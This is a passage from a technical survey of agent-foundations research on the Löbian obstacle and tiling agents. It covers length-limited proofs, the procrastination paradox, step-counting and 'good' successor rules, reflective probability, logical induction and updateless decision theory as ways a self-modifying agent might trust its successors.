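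Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a proof of 10n characters to rule out contradictions of up to n characters. A parent that can handle proofs of 10¹² characters can approve a successor with a limit of 10¹¹, and after nine generations the limit is 1,000. The parent and successor use the same theory, but the successor has to work with shorter proofs. Pudlák's bounds rule out large increases in the limit. In the cases with the tightest bounds, a parent with a large limit B can't approve a successor with a limit of B² this way, because the proof would have to be far longer than B. Whether a parent could approve a successor with the same limit as its own depends on the details of the proof system, and the bounds don't settle it.

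The parent would do better with a single proof that covers every limit. It could then fill in the number for its successor, using only about as many characters as the number has digits. Critch's main theorem shows why it can't have such a proof. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length.

**If T proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.**

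For this to hold, the limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, and how fast depends on how much longer a proof gets when T has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects the increase to be at most proportional to the original proof's length in a well-designed system, since a program can encode and check a proof efficiently. In that case, f(k) only needs to grow faster than the number of digits in k. The square of the number of digits would be enough, which is 400 for a k with 20 binary digits.

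The proof follows Löb's but also counts characters at each line. It replaces L with a formula equivalent to "if this formula has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) is smaller than f(k). Joining two proofs gives one slightly longer than their combined length, and the growth requirement keeps the total below f(k) once k is large.

Let p(k) be the statement that a certain act by a successor with parameter k leads to G or D. If the parent had a general proof that the successor's short proofs are reliable, it would also have a proof that the act is acceptable for every large k, before any successor has looked for one. As in the unlimited case, the parent could prove this reliability only for acts it can approve anyway.

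Critch applies the theorem to a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when k is large, although they seem bound to wait for each other until both give up. All of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked got the answer wrong at first. T can prove, for every k, that if there is a proof of at most k characters that the copies cooperate, then they do, because their code makes them. The theorem then implies that they cooperate when k is large. FairBot can safely meet the theorem's condition because finding the proof makes the statement true. The parent can't rely on this, because finding a proof that 3 × 5 = 12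 wouldn't make it true.

### The four requirements

According to the abstract of the 2013 draft, as given in the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, technical methods can avoid the obstacle but only partly address "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence". We can see what is left by comparing the constructions with the draft's four requirements. The agent should approve successors of its own design indefinitely. It should believe in general that their reasoning is reliable, and this belief should fit its beliefs about particular cases. Its reasons for trusting them should survive its own scrutiny. It should accept a theorem from an outside prover as readily as the same theorem from itself or a successor.

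| Construction | Indefinite tiling | Coherent general belief | Trust on reflection | Equal treatment of outside provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's condition | Yes | No, it proves that ψ fails somewhere | No | No |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes, for prohibitions | Partly, it has no false belief but no general one | Partly, if ψ refers to T₀ | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Partly, only if κ > 0 | Doubtful | No |
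| Length limits | No, if the limit has to shrink | No, only one limit at a time | Yes, up to the limit | Yes, up to the limit |

An agent with a length limit does well on the last two requirements because it has a proof that short proofs are reliable. That proof applies no matter who finds the short proofs, so the agent can rely on the report of any machine that uses T and keeps to the limit.

The two sequences handle outside provers badly because the agent's trust in a theory depends on the theory's position in the sequence. An agent that reasons in Herreshoff's T₀ can rely on a machine that reports theorems of T₁. It can also rely on one that uses T₂, since T₀ proves the schema for T₁ and T₁ proves the schema for T₂. But it can't rely on an equally good machine that uses T₀, even though it draws all its own conclusions in T₀.

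With parametric polymorphism, the agent's trust depends on when it acts, so it may build a device to do what it would itself refuse to do at the same moment and on the same evidence. Suppose an outside machine reports that T(κ) proves a certain action at time 1 safe for κ steps, but doesn't supply the proof. At time 1, the agent can infer from the report only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Its criterion requires κ, so it refuses. At time 0, however, it would approve a device that waits for such a report and then takes the action, because the extra step before the device acts makes up the difference.

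## Checking that a self-trusting agent still acts

An agent that trusts its successors can also fail by leaving its work to them forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Their agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice with the same code the next day. If it trusts its later selves enough, it never presses the button.

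### Why nobody presses the button

Suppose that each day the agent waits if its theory proves that it will press the button on some later day, and presses it that day otherwise. For simplicity, we assume that the agent finds any proof that exists. On Monday it can reason as follows.

1. If the agent waits today, then on Tuesday it will press the button unless its theory proves that it will press on some day after Tuesday. (From the agent's code.)
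2. If its theory proves that it will press on some day after Tuesday, then it will. (From the soundness schema.)
3. So if the agent waits today, it will press on Tuesday or later.

Line 3 is the proof the agent needs in order to wait, so it waits. The same three lines work on Tuesday and every day after that, with the days in them shifted forward to match.

For line 2, the agent's theory must prove the soundness schema for the theory it will use the next day, just as it had to for the agent to approve a successor. If the two theories are the same, that theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem and can justify any decision. But no contradiction appears in the agent's reasoning, which looks sensible on any given day. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whatever the details of the agent's design.

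The agent can also procrastinate with consistent theories. If it uses the theory Tₙ from Herreshoff's sequence on day n, it waits every day, because each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. For each particular day, T₀ can prove that the agent waits on that day, but it also proves that the agent presses on some day.

The same thing happens with any infinite sequence of theories that a program can list, if each theory contains PA and proves the schema for the next. In a write-up from a December 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem and credits it to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. In its general form, the theorem is that such theories have only nonstandard models. These models contain infinitely large numbers, and in them the agent does press the button, but on an infinitely late day.

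The agent can wait forever even when it is not indifferent between pressing now and pressing later. Suppose pressing wins $50 on day 1, $75 on day 2, $87.50 on day 3, and so on, with the gap to $100 halving each day, and the agent waits only if it can prove that waiting wins strictly more. With the same self-trust, it can prove each day that tomorrow's self will either take tomorrow's larger prize or wait for a still larger one, so it waits every day and wins nothing.

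An agent that uses ZFC every day can't prove line 2, so it presses on Monday. No other proof would let it wait, either. It presses only if there is some statement ZFC doesn't prove, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof that the agent will ever press would also prove that ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* likewise explains that the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency and that weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

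ZFC solves the paradox this way only because pressing is the fallback. If the fallback were waiting, the agent would press only if its suggester proposed pressing, with a proof that pressing is at least as good as waiting. The proof is easy, since pressing has the highest possible value, but the suggester isn't guaranteed to search for it.

### Deadlines and falling levels

The agent's argument depends on there always being a later day. Suppose the button counts only if the agent presses it by day 30, and the agent again uses Herreshoff's theories. On day 30, the claim that it will press in time on a later day is false. A consistent theory that can refute this claim can't also prove it, so the agent presses. On day 29, it can prove that it will press the next day, so it waits, as it did on every earlier day. The agent still procrastinates until the deadline, but it achieves its goal.

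Giving the agent a limited amount of trust has a similar effect. In the first partial solution that Fallenstein and Soares discuss, the agent starts seven levels above ZFC and drops one level with each rewrite. Waiting a day counts as a rewrite in the button problem, so the agent can wait seven times. On day 8 it has dropped to ZFC and presses the button, which would win it $99.61 with the growing prize.

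An agent that starts at level ω and picks a finite level when it first waits will also press the button eventually, though we can't say on which day until it has picked. In parametric polymorphism, trust falls one step at a time from an unspecified number κ. The agent can't prove that κ is above 0, so it doesn't wait at all.

But the falling levels also limit how often the agent can improve itself, and Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution very satisfactory.

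The second partial solution has no such limit. It uses Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories, in which each theory proves the next one sound only for statements that a calculation would refute if they were false. "The agent will press the button some day" isn't such a statement, because no amount of waiting would refute it. The agent therefore can't use line 2, so it presses the button at once.

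To make the sequence useful for goals other than prohibitions, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less weight. Each day has a reward between 0 and 1, and the weights of all the days add up to a finite total. The agent may take an action if it proves that the action's total weighted reward is at least as large as the fallback's. This condition can be restated in a form that a calculation would disprove if it were false. For any two dates, the action's weighted rewards up to the first date, plus all the weight remaining after it, must be at least as large as the fallback's weighted rewards up to the second.

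To apply this to the button, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let the agent earn a reward of 1 every day from the press onwards. Pressing on day 1 is worth 1 in total, and pressing on day 2 is worth 1/2. If the agent waits on day 1, it earns nothing that day and can earn at most 1/2 afterwards. If it presses on day 1, it earns 3/4 by the end of day 2. The first two days are therefore enough to refute the claim that waiting is as good as pressing, so an agent with a sound theory can't prove that claim.

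Weighting prevents endless delay by changing the goal. Pressing on day 20 is now worth only about 0.000002, almost the same as never pressing. This is reasonable for some tasks, but if a task matters just as much whenever the agent does it, the weights don't match what the designer wants. Slower-falling weights only postpone the day when the mismatch becomes noticeable. The rewards and weights must also be computable. Fallenstein and Soares regard finding a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

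### Counting the steps to failure

Some later work on LessWrong changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, the user cousin_it describes a program X that is either asked whether it wants chocolate or given the code of a program Y and asked whether to accept Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can consult an oracle that determines which statements PA proves, so the time needed to find proofs doesn't matter.

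Some winners are easy to write. X could say yes to chocolate and reject every successor, but then it could never improve. It could accept only an exact copy of itself, but then it would reject a version with one renamed variable. It could accept Y if PA proves that Y is a winner, but then it would reject itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

If X accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", then X accepts every program. It accepts itself because the statement is trivial when Y is X. For any other Y, call the statement P and suppose that PA proves it. Then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is one too, which is P. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. X therefore accepts even a program that refuses chocolate, which makes X a loser. P is then true because X is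 not a winner.

The rule that works compares how soon the two programs could lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y under this condition:

**PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.**

We read "in n steps" as "in n steps or fewer", so the condition means that Y can't lose sooner than X. If PA is sound, X is a winner:

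1. X can't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate.
2. Suppose X can't lose in n steps. PA has proved the condition for every Y that X accepts. Since PA is sound, no such Y can lose in n steps.
3. To lose in n + 1 steps, X would have to refuse chocolate or accept a program that can lose in n steps. It does neither, so it can't lose in n + 1 steps.
4. By induction, X can't lose in any number of steps.

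X accepts itself because no program can lose sooner than itself. It also accepts rewritten versions of itself that PA can prove behave the same way, and every program that PA proves will win.

Counting steps blocks the argument that ruined the previous rule. Suppose again that PA proves the condition for some Y, so that X accepts Y. If Y can lose in five steps, X can lose in six. This shows only that Y loses at most one step sooner than X, but the condition requires that Y lose no sooner. So PA can't show in this way that the condition holds whenever it is provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

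A commenter objected that Y could run X to completion and then refuse chocolate, which would make Y a loser even though it takes more computing steps than X. The author replied that a step means one program in the chain of successors, not a unit of running time. On that reading Y loses in one step, and X rejects it.

PA still doesn't prove that X is a winner. The proof above assumes that PA is sound, so the designer has to carry it out in a stronger theory. X can accept a successor equal to itself because it needs to show only that the successor is no worse than X.

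But although the rule lets X accept a successor that keeps PA, X still can't accept one that follows the same rule with the stronger theory PA+1. If PA+1 were inconsistent and PA weren't, the successor would accept a program that refuses chocolate, while X would reject it. The successor could then lose in two steps and X couldn't. To rule this out, PA would have to prove that PA+1 is consistent if PA is, and it can't, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

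The post also gives a variant, suggested by a correspondent named Wei, that doesn't count steps. Here X accepts Y if PA proves that Y accepts chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. If PA is sound, X would accept every program in any chain it starts, so they all accept chocolate. The author found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei's rejects.

### Requiring a later proof of safety

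Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returns to the chocolate problem and to the program that accepts only provable winners. That program can't accept itself, because it would have to prove now that all its later proofs will be right. Payor's remedy, which he credits to an earlier forum user, is to prove only that a safety proof will exist for each successor when the time comes. Let us call a program *good* in the following sense:

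**X is good if it says yes to chocolate and the theory T proves that every program X accepts is good.**

More exactly, T must have a separate proof for each accepted program. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so we can construct it the same way we constructed Löb's sentence L. The new program accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, it needs T to prove that if T proves Y is good, then T proves Y is good, which is trivial.

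A countdown through layers of assertibility limited Weaver's agents. Payor's definition avoids this countdown because "good" already contains all the layers, so the parent and successor can use the same criterion.

If T is sound, a good program is also a winner. A good program accepts chocolate, and T proves that each program it accepts is good. Because T is sound, those programs really are good, so they accept chocolate too, and the same argument applies to the programs they accept, and so on along the chain. The new program also accepts everything the original one did.

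Löb's theorem shows that all predicates satisfying the definition of "good" are equivalent. If T proves that two of them agree on every program, then they agree on what T proves good, and therefore on which programs are good. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they agree. A commenter had worried that many different predicates could satisfy the definition, so that an agent would trust exact copies but reject programs that used another version. The commenter later withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

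Payor still considers the method brittle. The new program rejects a program that accepts Y when T proves "T proves that Y is good". Such proofs are reliable if T is sound, but the agent can't infer "T proves that Y is good" from "T proves that T proves that Y is good". Payor says the method doesn't let the agent trust its own theory.

If the agent applies this method to the button, it procrastinates again. A day counts as *covered* if the agent presses on that day or T proves that the next day is covered. The agent waits if T proves that the next day is covered, and presses otherwise. This rule makes every day covered. T can prove this, so the agent waits every day and never presses. This can happen even if T is sound and the agent believes nothing false, because every day in an endless series can be covered without the agent ever pressing.

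The chocolate problem doesn't show this danger because the program must answer immediately, so refusing chocolate is a failure at a definite step. With the button, an agent can always wait one more day without failing at any definite step, so an agent that counted only definite failures could accept a successor that waits forever. To use step counting for the button, a designer must set a deadline and count missing it as a loss.

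### What to check before relying on the agent

The designer should first check whether the agent approves a successor with the same theory and action criterion but different code. The code should differ because an agent that accepts only exact copies would pass a test with a copy. The designer should also check that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the agent considers its options. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes an agent whose self-trust fails if it has to consider an action called "Explode" before it has correctly worked out what would happen if it continued.

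Next, the designer should check that the agent rejects harmful successors. An obvious test is whether it rejects a program that refuses chocolate. An agent using the rule "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" fails this test. A harder test uses a program that takes the chocolate but accepts a successor that refuses it. Suppose the agent uses the step-counting rule with the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Because this theory falsely proves its own inconsistency, it also proves that the agent accepts every program and loses in two steps. The harmful program also loses in two steps, so the theory proves that it loses no sooner than the agent, and the agent accepts it. With this theory, Payor's program accepts it too. Such tests can reveal a fault, but to show that the agent rejects every harmful successor, the designer needs a proof like the one for step counting and good reasons to think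 the theory is sound.

The last check is whether the agent ever acts when it is allowed to wait. Running it for a thousand days can't settle this, because an agent that will press the button on day 1,001 behaves until then like one that never will. The designer has to find something that limits the delay, such as a deadline, a level that falls with each postponement, or a loss of value that makes waiting provably worse. The designer should also check what the agent does when it finds no proof. If the task is to press the button, pressing should be the fallback. If the task is to write a pair of numbers that the agent hasn't found yet, no safe fallback can complete it, and whether the agent ever acts depends on its search.

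## Trusting oneself by probability instead of proof

The earlier example with a strong and a weak prover assumed that an agent could be 99 per cent confident in its own prover. To reach that figure, the agent needs probabilities for statements about its own reasoning, and these statements can refer to themselves just as Löb's sentence L does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft made little progress on assigning such probabilities. Its abstract, as quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, mentions only "a very crude extension" to probabilities and expected utility.

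### A system that knows its own probabilities

In the same year Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote a paper on probabilistic logic. MIRI announced it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. By that theorem, a theory can't contain a formula for its own truth, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences and be almost exactly right about those probabilities.

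P(φ) is the probability that the system gives to φ, and P('φ') is the system's own name for that number. P is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to every theorem of the underlying theory. The reflection principle, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states it, is:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.**

If P(φ) is 0.7, the system is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and within any narrower margin around 0.7, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. A comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version of this rule in which, if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, the system is certain that a < P(φ) < b. That can't be right, because if a and b were both 0.7, the system would be certain that its probability was both above and below 0.7.

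Now consider the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

1. If P(W) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that it was below 0.3. That is what W asserts, so P(W) would be 1.
2. If P(W) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that it was above 0.3 and therefore that W was false, so P(W) would be 0.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

From outside the system, we can see that W is false, since 0.3 is not less than 0.3, but the system can't determine this. It is certain that P('W') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives probability 0.3 to P('W') being slightly below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to the alternative. In the comments, one of the paper's authors called this a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

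The authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a P of this kind exists. The theorem doesn't tell us how to compute one.

### What the margin hides

The margin has a larger effect than the comparison with programming suggests, because it leads the system to give all its probability to nonstandard models of arithmetic, where some numbers are infinitely large. For any fraction p between 0 and 1, let W(p) be the sentence "P('W(p)') is less than p". The argument above shows that W(p) has probability exactly p. So the system gives probability p to the claim that P('W(p)') is below p, but it is also certain that P('W(p)') is within 1/n of p for each ordinary number n. A positive gap smaller than every such 1/n can exist only in a nonstandard model. These models therefore get probability at least p, and p can be as close to 1 as we like. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models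 of arithmetic* states this result for every coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle.

The same sentences show that the system can't believe the reflection principle in general. Let R be the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". The system can derive that if R is true, then P('W(p)') is exactly p and W(p) is false, so R and W(p) can't both be true. Since W(p) has probability p, R has probability at most 1 − p. This holds for every p below 1, so R has probability 0.

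*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves this impossibility. The post grew out of an attempt to build a system that gives its own reflection principle a small probability and becomes more confident in itself by repeatedly assuming the principle. It also reports that some coherent P does assign probability 1 to its own coherence and to the reflection principle, but that this P doesn't satisfy the principle. A system that does satisfy it is like an agent that uses Herreshoff's theories, because both are right about each particular case but wrong about the general claim.

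Procrastination also recurs. Suppose an agent waits on day n if it gives probability at least 0.9 to Late(n), the statement that it will press the button after day n. Otherwise it presses the button on day n.

1. Suppose P(Late(n + 1)) is below 0.9. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this, and so it is certain that the agent presses on day n + 1. Then P(Late(n)) is 1.
2. Suppose P(Late(n)) is below 0.9. Pressing after day n + 1 is also pressing after day n, so P(Late(n + 1)) is below 0.9 as well. By line 1, P(Late(n)) is then 1, which is a contradiction.
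3. So P(Late(n)) is at least 0.9 for every n, and the agent always waits.

Every day the agent is at least 90 per cent confident that it will press later, but it never does. The agent therefore still needs deadlines when it relies on high probability instead of proof.

### Where Löb's proof breaks

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. To see why, write B(φ, a) for "P('φ') is at least 1 − a". The three conditions behind Löb's proof then become:

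- If the system proves φ, it proves B(φ, c) for every c above 0.
- If B(φ → ψ, a) and B(φ, b), then B(ψ, a + b).
- If B(φ, a), then for any b and c above 0, the system gives probability at least 1 − c to B(φ, a + b).

The extra b in the last condition comes from the margin in the reflection principle. If P(φ) is exactly 0.99, the system can be certain that P(φ) is above 0.9899, but not that it is at least 0.99.

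This small loss stops Löb's proof. Suppose the system proves "if P('φ') is at least 0.95, then φ", and let L be equivalent to "if P('L') is at least 0.98, then φ". Following Löb's steps, we can derive "if P('L') is at least 0.99, then φ". We could replace 0.99 with 0.981 or 0.9801, but not with 0.98. L implies φ even when P('L') is exactly 0.98, so we can't derive L, and the last three lines of Löb's proof don't follow.

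A counterexample shows that no other proof can extend Löb's theorem from provability to a probability of at least 0.95. Let φ be "3 × 5 = 12", which the system refutes. If the system also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P('3 × 5 = 12') is below 0.95. It therefore proves "if P('3 × 5 = 12') is at least 0.95, then 3 × 5 = 12", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for this probability, the system would also have to prove that 3 × 5 = 12.

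The parent in the register problem lacked this kind of conditional for its successor's proofs. A parent that uses P has one, so it can conclude that a successor with the same P will not write 3 and 5, as long as the successor writes a pair only at a probability of 0.95 or more.

But the parent reaches this conclusion only because it may take the coherence of P as an axiom. A theory that took its own consistency as an axiom in the same way would be inconsistent. P avoids this because no program can compute a coherent P that gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, which also means that nobody can build the successor the parent trusts.

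Even then, the parent knows only that the successor won't act on statements the system can refute. When a statement is merely uncertain, such as whether a bridge will hold, the parent shouldn't expect to prove "if P('φ') is at least 0.95, then φ", since some statements with that probability are false. Demski and his co-authors note that Armstrong did not derive a positive result about successors from his observation. Such a result requires some assurance that the agent's later probabilities will be good guides to the truth, and that a real program can produce them.

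### Trust learned in a market

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes such a program, the Garrabrant inductor. The inductor revises its probabilities every day while a prover slowly lists the theorems of a theory T.

The definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices, and each must choose its trades in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The program that sets the prices is a logical inductor if no trader exploits them. The paper constructs one that simulates the traders and sets prices at which their trades can gain almost nothing.

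For example, suppose the program keeps underpricing a series of theorems that are easy to write down but take years to prove. A trader could buy shares in each of them and profit when the proofs arrive. Since no trader can profit without limit, the prices must approach $1 long before then. The price of "this distant digit of π is a 7" settles near 10 cents if nobody can quickly calculate such digits.

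An inductor comes to trust T in the same way. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If T is consistent, the inductor's probability that T has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same is true of stronger consistent theories, so an inductor over PA can learn to trust ZFC for proofs of any given length. An inductor can therefore gain confidence in a successor with a stronger theory than its own, which a proof-based agent cannot do. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, even when their contradictions are very long. But its probability for the general statement "T is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1, because T can neither prove nor disprove that statement.

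The inductor also needs to trust its own conclusions, most of which are unproved, and trusting T isn't enough for that. One theorem is that today's probability for φ is approximately today's expectation of the later probability. This can hold even when a reasoner distrusts its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that its later self will give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still 0.5.

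A better requirement would be that if the agent learns that its later probability for φ will be above p, its present probability for φ rises to at least p. But this fails for a sentence that asserts "my later probability for this sentence will be below p". If the later probability is above p, the sentence is false, and the agent already knows this. The self-trust theorem therefore uses a blurred threshold:

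**Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Indₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Indₙ)**

- φₙ is the nth sentence in a list that a program can write out quickly, and pₙ is the threshold for that sentence.
- Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Indₙ depends on the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on some later day f(n). It is 0 if that probability is pₙ or less and 1 if it is above pₙ by a small amount δₙ, and it rises evenly in between.
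- ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but the shortfall vanishes as n grows.

If the threshold is 0.95 and the agent expects Indₙ to be 0.4, it gives a probability of about 0.38 or more to φₙ being true and its later self being confident of it. Dividing 0.38 by 0.4 gives back the 0.95. Because of the blur, the agent can still expect to judge a paradoxical sentence better than its later self. For example, the agent now gives the sentence "my later probability for this will be below 0.5" a very low probability if it assumes the later probability will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it assumes the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5.

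The theorem can do the work of the five-line approval proof for the registers. With the earlier payoffs of $20 and −$1,000, the break-even probability for writing a pair is 1,000/1,020. Let φₙ be the claim that a certain pair is right, and let the later self write it with probability Indₙ, using this threshold. The agent's expected profit from letting the later self act is

1,020 · Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Indₙ) − 1,000 · Eₙ(Indₙ).

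By the theorem, this is at least −1,020 times the shortfall. The agent can therefore expect its later self to do no worse than leaving the registers alone, even without knowing whether that self will write anything. Ranking options by what they guarantee gives an agent an incentive to weaken itself. An inductor that compares expected values instead lacks that incentive once the shortfall is small.

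However, the theorem doesn't specify the day on which the shortfall becomes small. A shortfall of 0.01 would cost $10.20 in this example. It would also make the result uninformative if the agent expected Indₙ to be only 0.001, because p times 0.001 is far less than 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues list poor convergence bounds and inefficient use of resources among their inductor's drawbacks. The theorem also concerns the inductor's own later prices, so it doesn't directly cover a successor that forms its beliefs by another method.

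According to the same list, the inductor is not a decision-making algorithm. It may also have poor beliefs about what would follow if a false statement were true. An agent relies on beliefs of this kind whenever it compares the action it will take with those it won't.

A comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows how this can go wrong with the earlier, ideal P. Let G be the sentence "P('G') is less than 0.1", which therefore has probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and 0 if it is true, so it should be worth 9. Option B pays 5. But there seems to be a coherent P under which the agent is certain to choose B. Choosing A then has probability 0, and the reflection principle doesn't restrict what the agent believes about that case. It may believe that if it chose A, G would probably be true, which would make A worth less than 5. It would then choose B and never test that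 belief.

Logical inductors help with the button if the designer adds a moving deadline. Suppose the agent waits on day n only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to pressing the button between day n + 1 and day 2n. If it never pressed, all these predictions would be false, and a calculation would eventually refute each one. An inductor's probabilities for such a series approach 0, so they would fall below 0.9 and the agent would press. The agent must therefore press eventually, but we don't know how long this takes.

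### Letting the later self decide

Philosophers have studied a similar problem about experts. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and co-authors ask when a person should prefer to let someone else's opinions settle a decision. Their answer is a condition they call total trust. Applied to an agent and its later self, it says that for every quantity X and every number t,

**E_now(X, given that E_later(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.**

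They show that total trust holds exactly when the agent would rather leave any decision to the later self's opinions than make it now.

To see why, suppose there are two options, A and B, and let X be the value of A minus the value of B. The later self chooses A if it expects X to be at least 0. By total trust, the agent's current expectation of X in those cases is also at least 0, so leaving the choice to the later self is at least as good as choosing B now. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it is at least as good as choosing A now.

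The self-trust theorem has almost the same form as total trust, but it applies to the probabilities of sentences, replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, and holds only in the limit. Total trust is exact, which makes it too strong for an agent that can form every sentence about its later self, including a sentence χ defined as "my later probability for χ will be below 0.5".

1. If the later probability is 0.5 or more, χ is false. Total trust would then require a false sentence to have a probability of at least 0.5, so the agent must be certain that this case won't occur.
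2. The agent is therefore certain that χ is true.
3. It is also certain that the later probability for "not χ" will be above 0.5. By total trust, "not χ" must now have a probability of at least 0.5, which contradicts line 2.

An agent can still totally trust its later self about ordinary matters such as bridges and registers, and if it does, it has no reason to fix tomorrow's decision today. But total trust compares the later self only with the agent's present opinions. An agent might totally trust both a successor that uses PA+1 and one that uses PA, and still have to work out which it expects to do better.

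### Trust as leaving the later self alone

Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The definition depends on which modifications are possible. A design tiles if an agent of that design trusts its own later self. A proof that a design tiles must also show that every property the proof relies on will last.

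Many agents fail this test even when they reason perfectly. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10)/2, or $45. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses, because paying now only loses money. An agent that foresees this before the toss would want to modify itself so that it pays.

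Updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. When a UDT agent sees heads, it asks which response to heads has the highest expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw anything. It pays. In symbols, the first version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation o with the action a that maximises

**E(u, given that my response to o is a),**

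where u is the agent's utility and E uses the prior.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which can cause a different problem. Suppose the agent chooses twice between a green and a red button and forgets its first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its other choice will be green, it expects to earn $2 from pressing green and $4 from pressing red, so it presses red. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses at once and presses green both times.

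It is easy to prove that UDT 1.1 tiles. Demski and his co-authors assume that utility depends only on an agent's outward behaviour, so a self-modifying policy achieves no more than a policy that behaves the same way without modifying anything. Self-modification is therefore never strictly better. But the Vingean principle requires an agent to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict, and this agent never has to do that because it makes every decision in advance.

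They also give a short proof for UDT 1.0. It assumes that whenever some complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. They criticise this proof because the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, rather than because of how it makes them.

### The third theorem

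The third theorem replaces that assumption with five more specific ones. Suppose the agent can act tonight to force its response to one particular observation tomorrow. For example, a robot could rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron so that it will open box A when it makes that observation.

- Limited Self-Modification: each such act fixes exactly one response, at a different observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
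- Fine-Grained Fairness: the act is worth exactly as much as pretending to do it and then giving that response anyway. The robot could wave the soldering iron about and freely open box A tomorrow.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent plans to do its part of the best pair of actions tomorrow, without knowing which action that is. It expects this plan to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could name.
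- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best tomorrow on its own is also tomorrow's half of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what UDT 1.0 will tell it to do.

"Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing a tonight and b tomorrow. The modifying act is m, the pretence of it is m′, and the forced response is f. From line 2 onwards, "best" and "highest" refer only to acts tonight that modify nothing.

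1. Value of m = V(m′, f). (Fine-Grained Fairness)
2. This is at most the highest V(a, f) for any a, since m′ is one of the acts that a can stand for.
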